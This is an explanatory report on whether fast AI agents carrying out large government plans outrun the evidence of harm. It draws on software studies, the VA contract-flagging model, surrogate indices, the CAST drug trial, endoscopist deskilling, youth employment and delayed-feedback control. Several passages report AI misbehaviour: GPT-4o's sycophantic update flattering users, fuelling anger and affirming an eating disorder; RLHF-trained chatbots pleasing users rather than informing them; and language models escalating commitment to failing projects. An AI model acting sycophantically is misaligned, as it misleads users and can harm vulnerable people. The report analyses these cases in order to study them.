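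Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software work as a sandwich. People decide what to build, someone builds it, and people check the result and answer for it. AI has compressed the middle layer. They cite a finding that developers spend 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. By the slow-stage formula, instant coding would make a developer 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast, and the 30% rise in releases is within that range. They also pair the 30% with an eightfold rise in lines of code. But the eightfold figure is for agents that work alongside the developer, for which releases rose by 20%, so the gap between growth in code and growth in releases across all three generations is larger than they suggest.

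Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps during the first three months didn't rise in any of them. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which matters here because a ministry can use its own irrigation software without finding customers in an app store.

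The Bun example is compatible with the 30% figure because Sumner had already decided what to build, the tests did much of the checking, and one person could approve the result. When a principal can supply a complete specification and an automatic test, most of the slow stages disappear.

### Building things

Few large physical plans come with either. In an interview on the website Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk recalled a 2017 conversation with a man who is now very famous in Silicon Valley. The man pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Mounk remarked that California's housing crisis was as bad as ever in 2026.

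Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 started operating about five years after it applied to join the grid, compared with under two years for projects from the early 2000s. Building a solar farm takes only part of that time. Much of the rest is spent on studies of how the new plant would affect the grid, on permits and on arguments over who pays for new lines.

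Some of this is office work that agents could speed up. A grid study is largely a computer simulation and a permit is a decision, so an authority that gave both to agents might cut years from the wait. The developer would still have to order transformers and persuade landowners to accept a power line. An authority could rule on an objection in a day, but neighbours would need longer to find out about the plan and write the objection.

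The plowing of the steppe and Henan's dam campaign suggest that a determined government can remove many of these delays without AI. The state supplied tractors and labour on a huge scale and didn't wait for anyone's consent. The supply of tractors still limited the pace of plowing, but permits and objections slow only a principal who has to respect them.

### If machines build the machines

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expect the slow stages to speed up as well. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total research effort AI can supply is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

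*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by their colleagues Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to physical work. At first, AI would tell each human worker what to do and how. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, the total stock of robots and factories would double about once a year. Much later, molecule-sized machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

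This is a serious objection to the slow-stage formula, which assumes that the remaining stages stay slow. If the number of robot excavators doubled every year, one would become about 1,000 in ten years. If canals in different villages don't depend on one another, 1,000 excavators could dig them all at once.

The forecast depends on AI that can do practically all mental work and on robots that can do a builder's job, and neither exists yet. The tenfold gain from better-directed human labour needs no new robots, so it could come sooner, but the software studies give little support for it. In those studies, too, AI sped up some of the work while people did the rest, and releases rose by 30%. More excavators also wouldn't remove the delays caused by steps that must be done in order, or by a farmer who refuses to sell. But if Davidson and Hadshar are right, the one-year irrigation scheme would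 become realistic, and the problem of slow harm would apply to dams and fields as well as to code and paperwork.

### One decision applied to many contracts

The clearest current example of a flawed instruction carried out quickly comes from office work. In early 2025 the Trump administration told US agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, an engineer from the administration's cost-cutting team wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts the department could do without. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025.

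The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning dispensable, and wrongly valued more than a thousand at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all and that its staff had reviewed the decisions. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancellations to the program's list, including one for the upkeep of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, but couldn't establish how many the program had caused.

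The case fits the slow-stage formula. Reading thousands of contracts would have taken a team of lawyers months, and the model did it almost instantly. Human review was the next slow stage, which may be why the department cancelled far fewer contracts than the program flagged. The 30-day deadline put pressure on that stage too.

Such cases may be rare. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think badly supervised coding agents make the news because they are unusual, but admit that nobody has good data on whether careless use is becoming more common. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, reports that early adopters in some industries use bots to negotiate contracts and match invoices to deliveries,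 but that most businesses are moving slowly.

But slow diffusion is weaker protection against a single powerful principal. Electrifying industry took decades because thousands of factory owners each had to rebuild. To cancel 2,000 contracts, a government only has to change how one office works, and the contractors don't have to adopt anything. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), from Kapoor's newsletter, makes a similar exception for criminals and other attackers, since someone who wants to do harm doesn't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. A ministry acting on its own authority has some of the same freedom, though courts and auditors may constrain it.

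### Which plans agents can compress now

The plans that agents can already speed up consist almost entirely of decisions, payments, rules and code. A tax authority could reassess every small business in a week, or a welfare office could apply a new eligibility rule to a million claimants overnight. Each step takes effect when a computer record changes, and the principal can order it without further consent. If a person must check each decision, as most laws on individual benefits probably should require, the plan can move only as fast as the checkers work. For a factory, a railway or the irrigation scheme, agents would save some months of office work and perhaps years on permits, but the main work would take about as long as before.

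Plans that withdraw something are easier to speed up than plans that build something. Connecting 1,000 villages to canals takes years of digging, but a ministry can cancel the maintenance contracts for their pumps in an afternoon. The pumps will keep running for a while, and by the time the first one breaks down, the ministry may have cancelled the contracts for every other province too.

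## The case that AI can shorten the wait for evidence

A ministry that cancels pump maintenance can learn of the damage before a pump fails. A vibration sensor can detect a worn bearing weeks earlier, and an AI system could check the readings from every pump in the province each night. On this view, the pace at which harm develops in soils and bodies explains only part of the harm lag. The rest is the time it takes to detect damage, which often leaves measurable traces while it is still developing.

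### Where the time goes

The table splits the lag for several harms into latency and detection time. The split is a rough judgement and not from a published source.

| Harm | Latency | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Wind erosion on the heavier steppe soils | Six years or more | Short, since dust storms are hard to miss |
| Salt in the ministry's fields | Three years | One year |
| Birth defects from thalidomide | About eight months | Most of four years |
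| Loss of skill among Polish endoscopists | Three months or less | More than three years |
| Fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI | Unclear | Up to three years, with the cause still in dispute |

For most ecological harms, the delay is mainly latency, because silt, salt and soil change slowly and the result is then plain to see. Among bodily harms, the harm from a drug that injures within months can go unrecognised for years because each doctor sees only a few cases, whereas the delay for a cancer that takes decades to grow is mostly latency. Economic changes enter payroll and tax records within weeks, but their causes are hard to identify. Social harms such as a loss of skill may go unnoticed because nobody measures them.

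AI can shorten detection time directly, by reading more records than people can. To shorten the wait caused by latency, it has to find a sign that comes before the harm, because it can't make salt build up or a tumour grow any faster.

### Continuous monitoring

Satellites photograph most farmland every few days, and software can compare thousands of fields to pick out bare ground, stunted crops or a white crust of salt. The images can't show salt below the surface, so the ministry would also need probes in the ground. For a reservoir, satellite images show muddy water, and a boat with an echo sounder can measure how much silt has settled.

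Suppose salt in the soil rises by one unit a year and begins to hurt the crop after three years. Probes in 50 villages could show the rise after one year, two years before the crop begins to suffer. Rain, fertiliser and imperfect instruments throw off the measured change in a single village by about two units either way, but the average across 50 villages is off by only about 0.28 units, so a rise of one unit stands out clearly. After three months the rise is only a quarter of a unit, and the ministry couldn't tell it from chance. To be as sure at three months as it would be after a year, it would need probes in 800 villages.

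Better instruments would help more than extra villages. Halving the error of each reading helps as much as using four times as many villages, and it puts nobody else at risk. If AI makes soil readings cheaper and more accurate, it weakens the case for wider use as a way to learn.

An early reading also makes the delay from a hold point much shorter. If the ministry can pause for one year instead of four after the first 50 villages, the agents connect the last village in year 3 rather than year 6, and the average wait for water falls from 4.8 years to about two. At a 20% chance of a flaw, the one-year pause makes sense if ruined fields would harm a village more than four years without water. For the four-year pause, that threshold is 16 years.

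But without a pause, the probes would not get a two-year rollout stopped before it finished. The warning would come after one year, the ministry would take another year to order a stop, and by then the agents would have connected all 1,000 villages.

Governments have proposals for this kind of monitoring but little evidence on how well it works. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), a commentary, suggests that state and local governments use AI to track whether housing, health and climate policies are working. The AI would alert officials to unintended consequences, forecast the effects of each option and recommend budget changes. The commentary's example is an imagined county choosing a site for low-income housing. It reports no trial, so it provides no evidence that the alerts would be accurate or early.

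### Forecasting from a known mechanism

For some harms, people understand the cause well enough to calculate when the harm will arrive. A reservoir is the simplest case:

$$\text{years to filling} = \frac{\text{usable volume}}{\text{volume of sediment trapped each year}}$$

The Yellow River carried an average of 1.57 billion tonnes of sediment a year past Sanmenxia. Assuming a cubic metre of settled silt weighs about 1.3 tonnes, a dam that trapped all of it would lose 1.2 billion cubic metres of storage a year. The reservoir as built held 9.75 billion cubic metres at flood-control level, so it would have filled in about eight years. At the rate it actually lost storage in its first eighteen months, it would have filled in about ten.

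This harm has a long and fixed latency, but people could predict it before it appeared. Huang Wanli was able to warn about the silt in 1957 because the river's sediment load was already known. If a principal believes such a forecast and acts on it, the harm lag no longer matters for that harm, and the committed share can be zero.

The hard part is choosing the inputs. The larger reservoir of the original design would fill in 30 years if it took in 1.2 billion cubic metres of sediment a year. Tree planting upstream was expected to reduce the sediment, which would extend the time to 37.5 years under the Soviet experts' forecast and 60 years under the Chinese experts' forecast. A planner who wanted the dam could choose the most convenient figure and still do the arithmetic correctly. The formula also doesn't predict where the silt will settle, which the planners at Sanmenxia misjudged.

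AI could run calculations like this for every dam a government is considering, and try thousands of combinations of inputs to see which inputs matter. Where nobody knows the mechanism, it could also learn to forecast from past data. But a large new plan may create conditions that the data don't contain. At Tongguan, the volume of silt predicted the later height of the riverbed fairly well, but not in the reservoir's first years. A forecaster trained on the later decades would have failed in the first years after a new dam, when the operators most needed it. Testing it on held-out years from those later decades would not have exposed the weakness.

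### Early measures that stand in for later ones

Medical researchers and technology companies often use an early measure in place of a late outcome. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues developed a way to combine several such measures into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the late outcome.

Suppose the ministry has records from older irrigation schemes, with soil salt, groundwater depth and leaf colour after one year and the harvest after six. It first fits a formula, μ(S, X), for the average later harvest, given the early measures S and fixed features X such as soil type. In the new scheme, it takes the same measures after one year, puts them through the formula and compares villages with and without canals:

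$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{canal}] - E[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{no canal}]$$

This gives an estimate of the sixth harvest five years early. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for the estimate to be right. First, the villages with and without canals must be comparable at the start, which the ministry can arrange by choosing at random which villages get canals. Second, the relation between early measures and harvests must be the same in the new scheme as in the old ones. Third, the early measures must capture every way the canal affects harvests, so that once the ministry knows a village's salt, groundwater and leaf colour, learning whether it has a canal adds nothing to the forecast of its harvest.

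That last condition fails if canals also spread a crop disease that appears in the fourth year. The old records can also exaggerate how much drains helped, if richer farmers had both better drains and better seed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes of this kind can lead researchers to overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measures but worsens the long-term outcome.

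Online companies have more experience than anyone else in judging long-term effects from short experiments, since each large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year and most last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. At Netflix, a review of 200 experiments found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with the revenue a company earned over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect.

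The exceptions are more worrying for a principal who fears slow harm. Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing made its search results worse on purpose, users at first searched more because they had to keep rephrasing their questions, but then they came back less often.

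The workshop also concluded that an index works well only for changes similar to those it was built from, so one built from changes to notifications may be misleading for changes to search results. It further concluded that companies have little long-term data on harmful changes because they stop obviously bad experiments early. The index is therefore least tested on harmful changes, which matter most here. Large plans offer even less data, since a ministry might have records from five irrigation schemes, while a platform can run thousands of experiments on the same product. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for companies with this much data.

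### The heart-drug trial

A grim example of the surrogate paradox comes from medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. These patients die suddenly more often. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

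Enrolment began in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main trial. They then received either a drug or a placebo at random. So the early measure, extra beats, had already improved in every patient who got a drug.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
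| Deaths, over ten months on average | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Alive after one year | 90% | 95% |

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two drugs more than doubled the death rate, with about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began. The patient and death counts are from NEJM Journal Watch (1991), and the survival rates are from the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

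A richer set of early measures might not have helped. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the abstract of the final report, says that fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other nonfatal events were equally common in both groups. An AI analysis that combined them all would still have shown a drug that stopped the extra beats and did no visible harm. Nobody could have calculated the danger in advance, because the investigators didn't know how the drugs killed people. They found the danger by counting deaths in two randomly chosen groups.

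CAST doesn't show that early measures are useless. Salt in the soil helps ruin the harvest, so salt is much less likely to rise while harvests stay safe than extra heartbeats were to fall while deaths rose. But low salt doesn't rule out other damage from the canals, so early measures are a safer reason to stop than to carry on.

### Training AI on simulated consequences

An AI system that advises people could also learn from simulated consequences of its advice instead of waiting for the real ones. Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A customer may be delighted with a chatbot's television recommendation, then angry a week later when the television turns out to lack the promised resolution. A chatbot trained only on the first reaction learns to please customers rather than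 inform them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delayed the rating of each conversation until a language model had simulated what the customer would choose and what would follow. They tried this *hindsight simulation* with advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using 10,000 training examples for each task. A language model also stood in for the customers during training.

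They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 real people, who had to find out about products whose features were hidden. "Value of the choice" is −1 for a product that fails the buyer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Value of the choice | Regret rate |
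|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers liked the two chatbots equally until they saw the outcome. A chatbot trained on simulated customers did better with real ones, which gives some support to using language models to simulate people. It also did better on tests of truthfulness than a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, although it was trained only on shopping.

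However, the outcome in this experiment was whether a product met a stated requirement, and the answer was already in a table of product features. The test scenarios were new, but they covered the same kinds of shopping as the training data. So the study doesn't test whether a model can foresee a harm that nobody has recorded. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need a more adaptive simulation.

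In their theory, the chatbot can't raise its score by making customers too hopeful, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales talk. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. But removing the reason to mislead people does not make the forecast correct. If the simulator leaves out salt, it will predict green fields in year ten, and the ministry's advisers will honestly recommend the canals.

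### The Polish endoscopists

AI adoption has itself had slow effects that show how hard it can be to judge effects early. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that points out likely growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues later studied colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

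HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they had AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If doctors did lose skill, they lost it within three months. The journal published the study in August 2025, more than three years after the last of those examinations. Nearly all of the delay was therefore in noticing the loss, even though the hospitals had the records all along. Software that compared detection rates every month could have flagged a possible decline in 2022.

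A researcher needs about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a fall of only two points with the same probability takes about 7,800 in each period. A single centre might take years to collect that many, but a national health service could do it quickly if its hospitals shared their records.

An early alarm would not have shown what caused the drop, though. The study was observational, and the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. That would help explain why, even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later examinations, which is lower than their earlier unaided rate, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). Randomised trials usually find that such AI raises detection. The drop varied greatly between the centres, The Hospitalist reports, and endoscopists whom a Japanese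 hospital followed from 2021 to 2023 kept up their unaided performance. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

The detection rate is also an early measure. Patients are harmed when a missed adenoma becomes cancer, which usually takes years. Faster analysis could bring the warning forward by three years, but researchers could not yet count the resulting cancers at that point.

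### Young workers and two explanations

The second case has much better monitoring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages for employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. The August 2026 edition runs to June 2026, so its latest data were only about two months old.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap was 15% in data through July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment has not collapsed. The change comes mainly from companies hiring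 fewer young people rather than from layoffs.

AI could explain the fall in junior hiring, but so could working from home, which makes new staff harder to supervise and teach. Many office jobs are exposed to both. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries up to 2025, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. High exposure to either one, analysed separately, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, and they often couldn't distinguish it from zero.

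The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a working paper by Joshua Mask that found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

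Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that remote work explains little of the gap in their data. When they compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the decline for young workers is about 18 points, or 15 after adjusting for remote work. The decline also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, and is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the two studies differ because they use different data. One identifies junior workers by age, and the other by role and work history.

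Their own checks leave plenty of doubt. Adjusting for education halves the decline, from 18 points to 9, although education may be part of how AI affects jobs. Of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020, about 13 points reversed a pandemic boom in exposed jobs. A national survey for 2022 to 2024 shows a gap of only 2 points, within the margin of error, compared with 13 in the payroll data. They say they have not shown that AI is the cause.

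The evidence still favours taking AI seriously as one cause, because the gap has kept growing since the pandemic boom reversed. Stanford now publishes a monthly dashboard, but this shortens only the detection time. The argument over causes is part of the response time and has already lasted a year. More records of the same kind may not settle it, because the same occupations adopted both remote work and AI within a few years of each other.

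### Which lags AI can shorten

AI can help most where the damage is already recorded but nobody has read the records, as with thalidomide or the endoscopists. It could cut detection time from years to weeks if someone collects the records and is willing to look. For silt and salt, AI can't shorten the delay before the harm appears, but it can predict the outcome from a known mechanism and correct the forecast with early readings. Where nobody knows the mechanism, as in CAST, an early measure may mislead, and the principal has to wait for the outcome.

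In all of these cases, the principal also needs something to compare with. The ministry has an advantage over the researchers who study young workers, because it decides who gets a canal and when. It can have its agents connect villages in random order, which adds little work. If harvests then fall in the villages connected early but not in those connected later, drought is an unlikely explanation, since it would affect both groups.

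A fast rollout leaves less time to compare early villages with late ones. If the agents take ten years to finish, the first villages reach the harmful stage ten years before the last. If they take two years, the gap is two harvests, and if they take a few weeks, every field starts to fail in the same season. The ministry would then have excellent data on the failures in 1,000 villages, but it could not easily rule out the weather as the cause unless it had left some villages without canals.

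## Whether a fast executor can stop and repair as quickly as it builds

If fields fail in 1,000 villages in the same season, the ministry at least has an executor that can respond quickly. AI agents stop when the ministry tells them to, and they have no careers that depend on the canals. If they could organise 1,000 connections in two years, perhaps they could organise 1,000 repairs just as fast. On this view, a flawed plan may do less harm when carried out by fast, obedient agents than by slow officials who defend their work.

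### Why people carry on with failing projects

Officials often defend their work. Researchers call the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing project because of what one has already put in *escalation of commitment*. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, participants funded one of two company divisions, learned how it had done, and then divided a second sum between the two. They were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) cites studies of the same tendency in real projects, including the Shoreham nuclear power plant and Denver International Airport. Besides personal responsibility, common explanations are the money already spent and the belief that the project is nearly finished. A faster rollout could strengthen that belief, because the project is closer to completion when the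 bad news arrives.

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. After poor results, it put $4.65 million of a new $20 million into the division it had chosen earlier, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had made the choice. It therefore cut its losses, slightly more so when the mistake was its own. But when two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. These results all come from one older model. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

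An agent that gives bad advice of this kind can still obey a direct order to halt. But the committed share is already calculated for an immediate halt, so obedience can't lower it. The response time depends on the ministry's officials, whose careers are still at stake. Agents could shorten it by running the soil tests sooner, or lengthen it by recommending more canals if the ministry asks for their advice.

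### A chatbot update withdrawn in five days

Reversing a plan can mean stopping new work, undoing finished work, or undoing its effects. Software is a good example of the difference because finished work is so easy to undo.

OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its model GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

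Withdrawing the update therefore took about as long as releasing it, which fits the optimistic view. But the update had reached everyone two days before the problem was clear, so the committed share was 100%. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and a small trial with users, as the case for holding back recommends. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure. OpenAI thinks the training may have gone wrong in a similar way, since it gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

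Restoring the old version changed only what ChatGPT would write next. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and got replies that celebrated hunger. Someone who really had the disorder would still have had those replies after the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI couldn't undo a belief the model had strengthened or a decision a user had made in anger. OpenAI's account gives no count of people harmed, so these are possible effects, and nobody knows how common they were.

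### Slower materials

OpenAI also had a working older version to go back to, which few physical plans preserve. The table compares five kinds of plan. The times for the chatbot, the dam and the steppe come from the cases in this report, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Plan | Stop new work | Undo finished work | Undo its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Hours | About a day for GPT-4o | Users keep the beliefs they formed and the results of what they did |
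| Spending programme | Days | Weeks or months to restore a payment or contract | A patient may have missed treatment, or a supplier may have closed |
| Dam | Days or weeks | Eight years to rebuild the outlets at Sanmenxia | The riverbed upstream was still about three metres higher than in 1960 |
| Plowed steppe | One season | Over a decade to re-equip the farms | Some fields still gave very low yields some sixty years later |
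| AI that erodes a skill | Minutes to switch it off | The same | Unknown |

The last entry is unknown because the study of Polish endoscopists did not follow doctors who gave up the AI to see whether they improved again.

Agents can speed up the work in the middle column when it consists of decisions and code, or when they have enough machines. They can speed up the right-hand column only while the effects depend on someone taking action. Removing salt from a field requires drains, which agents could help to lay, and then several years of washing.

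Suppose the ministry halts in year 5 and then lays drains in the order in which it connected the villages. Once a village has drains, the salt takes three years to wash out, as long as it took to build up. The gates stay open until the drains are in. A village then loses as many harvests as there were years between its connection and its repair, or none if the drains arrive within three years. This gives the following totals of lost harvests, counting one village's harvest for one year as one:

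| | Repair 100 villages a year | Repair 500 villages a year |
|---|---|---|
| Connect 100 villages a year (500 at the halt) | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Connect 500 villages a year (1,000 at the halt) | 9,000 | 5,000 |

After a fast rollout, fast repair cuts the loss from 9,000 harvests to 5,000. But an executor that builds and repairs quickly still causes twice the loss of one that does both slowly, because each village suffers for five years in either case and the fast executor has connected twice as many. Building slowly and repairing quickly is the best combination, although it makes every village wait longer for water if the design turns out to be sound.

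Closing all the gates on the day of the halt would protect the 300 villages that the slow executor had connected in the previous three years. After the fast rollout, closing them would protect no villages, because every village would already have had three years of salt.

The drains are themselves a large plan that the ministry carries out quickly. If they have a flaw, such as carrying the salt into a river that other villages drink from, it may also take years to show.

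### Correcting on old news

Some repairs need repeated adjustment. Suppose the canals have raised the groundwater under the fields. If it stays too high, salt rises with it, and if it falls too low, the crops go dry. The ministry has no probes and judges the level by the harvest, which reflects the level τ years earlier. Let x be the height of the water above its target. Each year the agents lower the water by a fraction k of the excess that the harvest shows, or let it rise if the harvest shows that it is too low:

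$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

A fast executor can make k large, because it can install and run more pumps in a year. It can't make τ any smaller.

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how the product kτ determines the water level's behavior. If kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the water settles smoothly at its target. Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, it swings above and below the target, but the swings die out. Above π/2, the swings grow. For a four-year delay, these two thresholds correspond to k values of about 0.09 and 0.39 a year.

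Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both limits with elementary mathematics. Trying a solution of the form x = e^(λt) gives λ = −ke^(−λτ). Multiplying by τ and writing z for λτ turns this into

$$ze^{z} = -k\tau$$

For real z, the left side is never less than −1/e, so a solution without swings exists only if kτ is at most 1/e. The swings keep a constant size when λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, which requires ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2. One full swing then takes four times the delay, or 16 years in this example.

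The table is calculated from the equation and starts with water that has been 100 cm too high for at least four years. Negative numbers mean the water is too low.

| Year | k = 0.09 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cm | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| 4 | 64 cm | 0 cm | −100 cm |
| 8 | 34 cm | −50 cm | −100 cm |
| 12 | 17 cm | −17 cm | 167 cm |
| 16 | 8 cm | 21 cm | 100 cm |
| 20 | 4 cm | 16 cm | −260 cm |

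At k = 0.25, the agents lower the water by 25 cm a year and reach the target in year 4. But the harvest that year still reflects the level in year 0, so they keep pumping, and by year 8 the water is half a metre too low. At k = 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last. Real officials might blame the weather at first, but they would probably change the rule before year 20.

The ministry could tell the agents to correct only 9% of the excess a year, even though they can work faster. Probes would help more by cutting the delay from four years to one, which raises both limits fourfold. The equation assumes that all the news is equally old. If its ages are instead exponentially distributed with the same average, Haskovec gives a stricter limit for smooth settling, kτ ≤ 1/4, but the swings always die out eventually, however large k is.

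### Allowing for work already under way

An intelligent executor could avoid the overshoot without slowing down. It knows how much it has pumped in the past four years, so it can subtract that amount from the level the harvest shows to estimate today's level and stop in time.

Engineers call this method a Smith predictor. In Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, the controller acts on the signal

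$$y_f = y - y_n + y_0$$

where y is the delayed measurement, y_n is what a model predicts that measurement should be, and y_0 is the model's prediction without the delay. If the model and its delay are exactly right, y and y_n cancel and the controller can work as if there were no delay. The agents could then use k = 0.5 without any overshoot. The harvest would still take four years to reflect the improvement.

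Errors in the model bring the problem back. Suppose a canal leaks enough to raise the groundwater by 5 cm a year and the model leaves this out. Its estimate of today's level will be 20 cm too low for as long as the leak goes unrecognised. A wrong delay is more dangerous, because the predictor then counts some of its pumping twice or misses some. Wafi derives a condition that guarantees stability if the error in the delay is small enough, for systems that settle by themselves. The same reasoning, applied here to the groundwater equation, guarantees that the water will settle if

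$$k \times |\text{error in the delay}| < 1$$

Larger errors may still be harmless, but this is no longer guaranteed. At k = 0.5 the ministry can misjudge the delay by up to two years. If it corrects ten times faster, it has to know the delay to within about ten weeks. A planner who estimated the delay for the steppe's heavy soils from its light ones would have been wrong by at least five years.

The method also has a limit that better data can't remove. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) explains that a Smith predictor can control a quantity that only accumulates, like this groundwater, but can't stabilise one that grows faster and faster on its own. A fish population breeding in the reservoir can grow this way.

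### People and AI agents in the Beer Game

People are bad at allowing for what they have already set in motion, even when the information is in front of them. John Sterman of MIT tested this with the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they order beer from the next player up the chain, and it arrives several weeks later. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5.

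In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989), Sterman analyzed the 11 of 48 beer distribution games that had reliable records, covering 44 players. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same information. Customer demand rose by four cases, but the factories' orders rose from four cases to an average peak of 32. By Sterman's estimate, players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Most players blamed the customers, and when asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, they usually drew a large rise and fall that had never happened.

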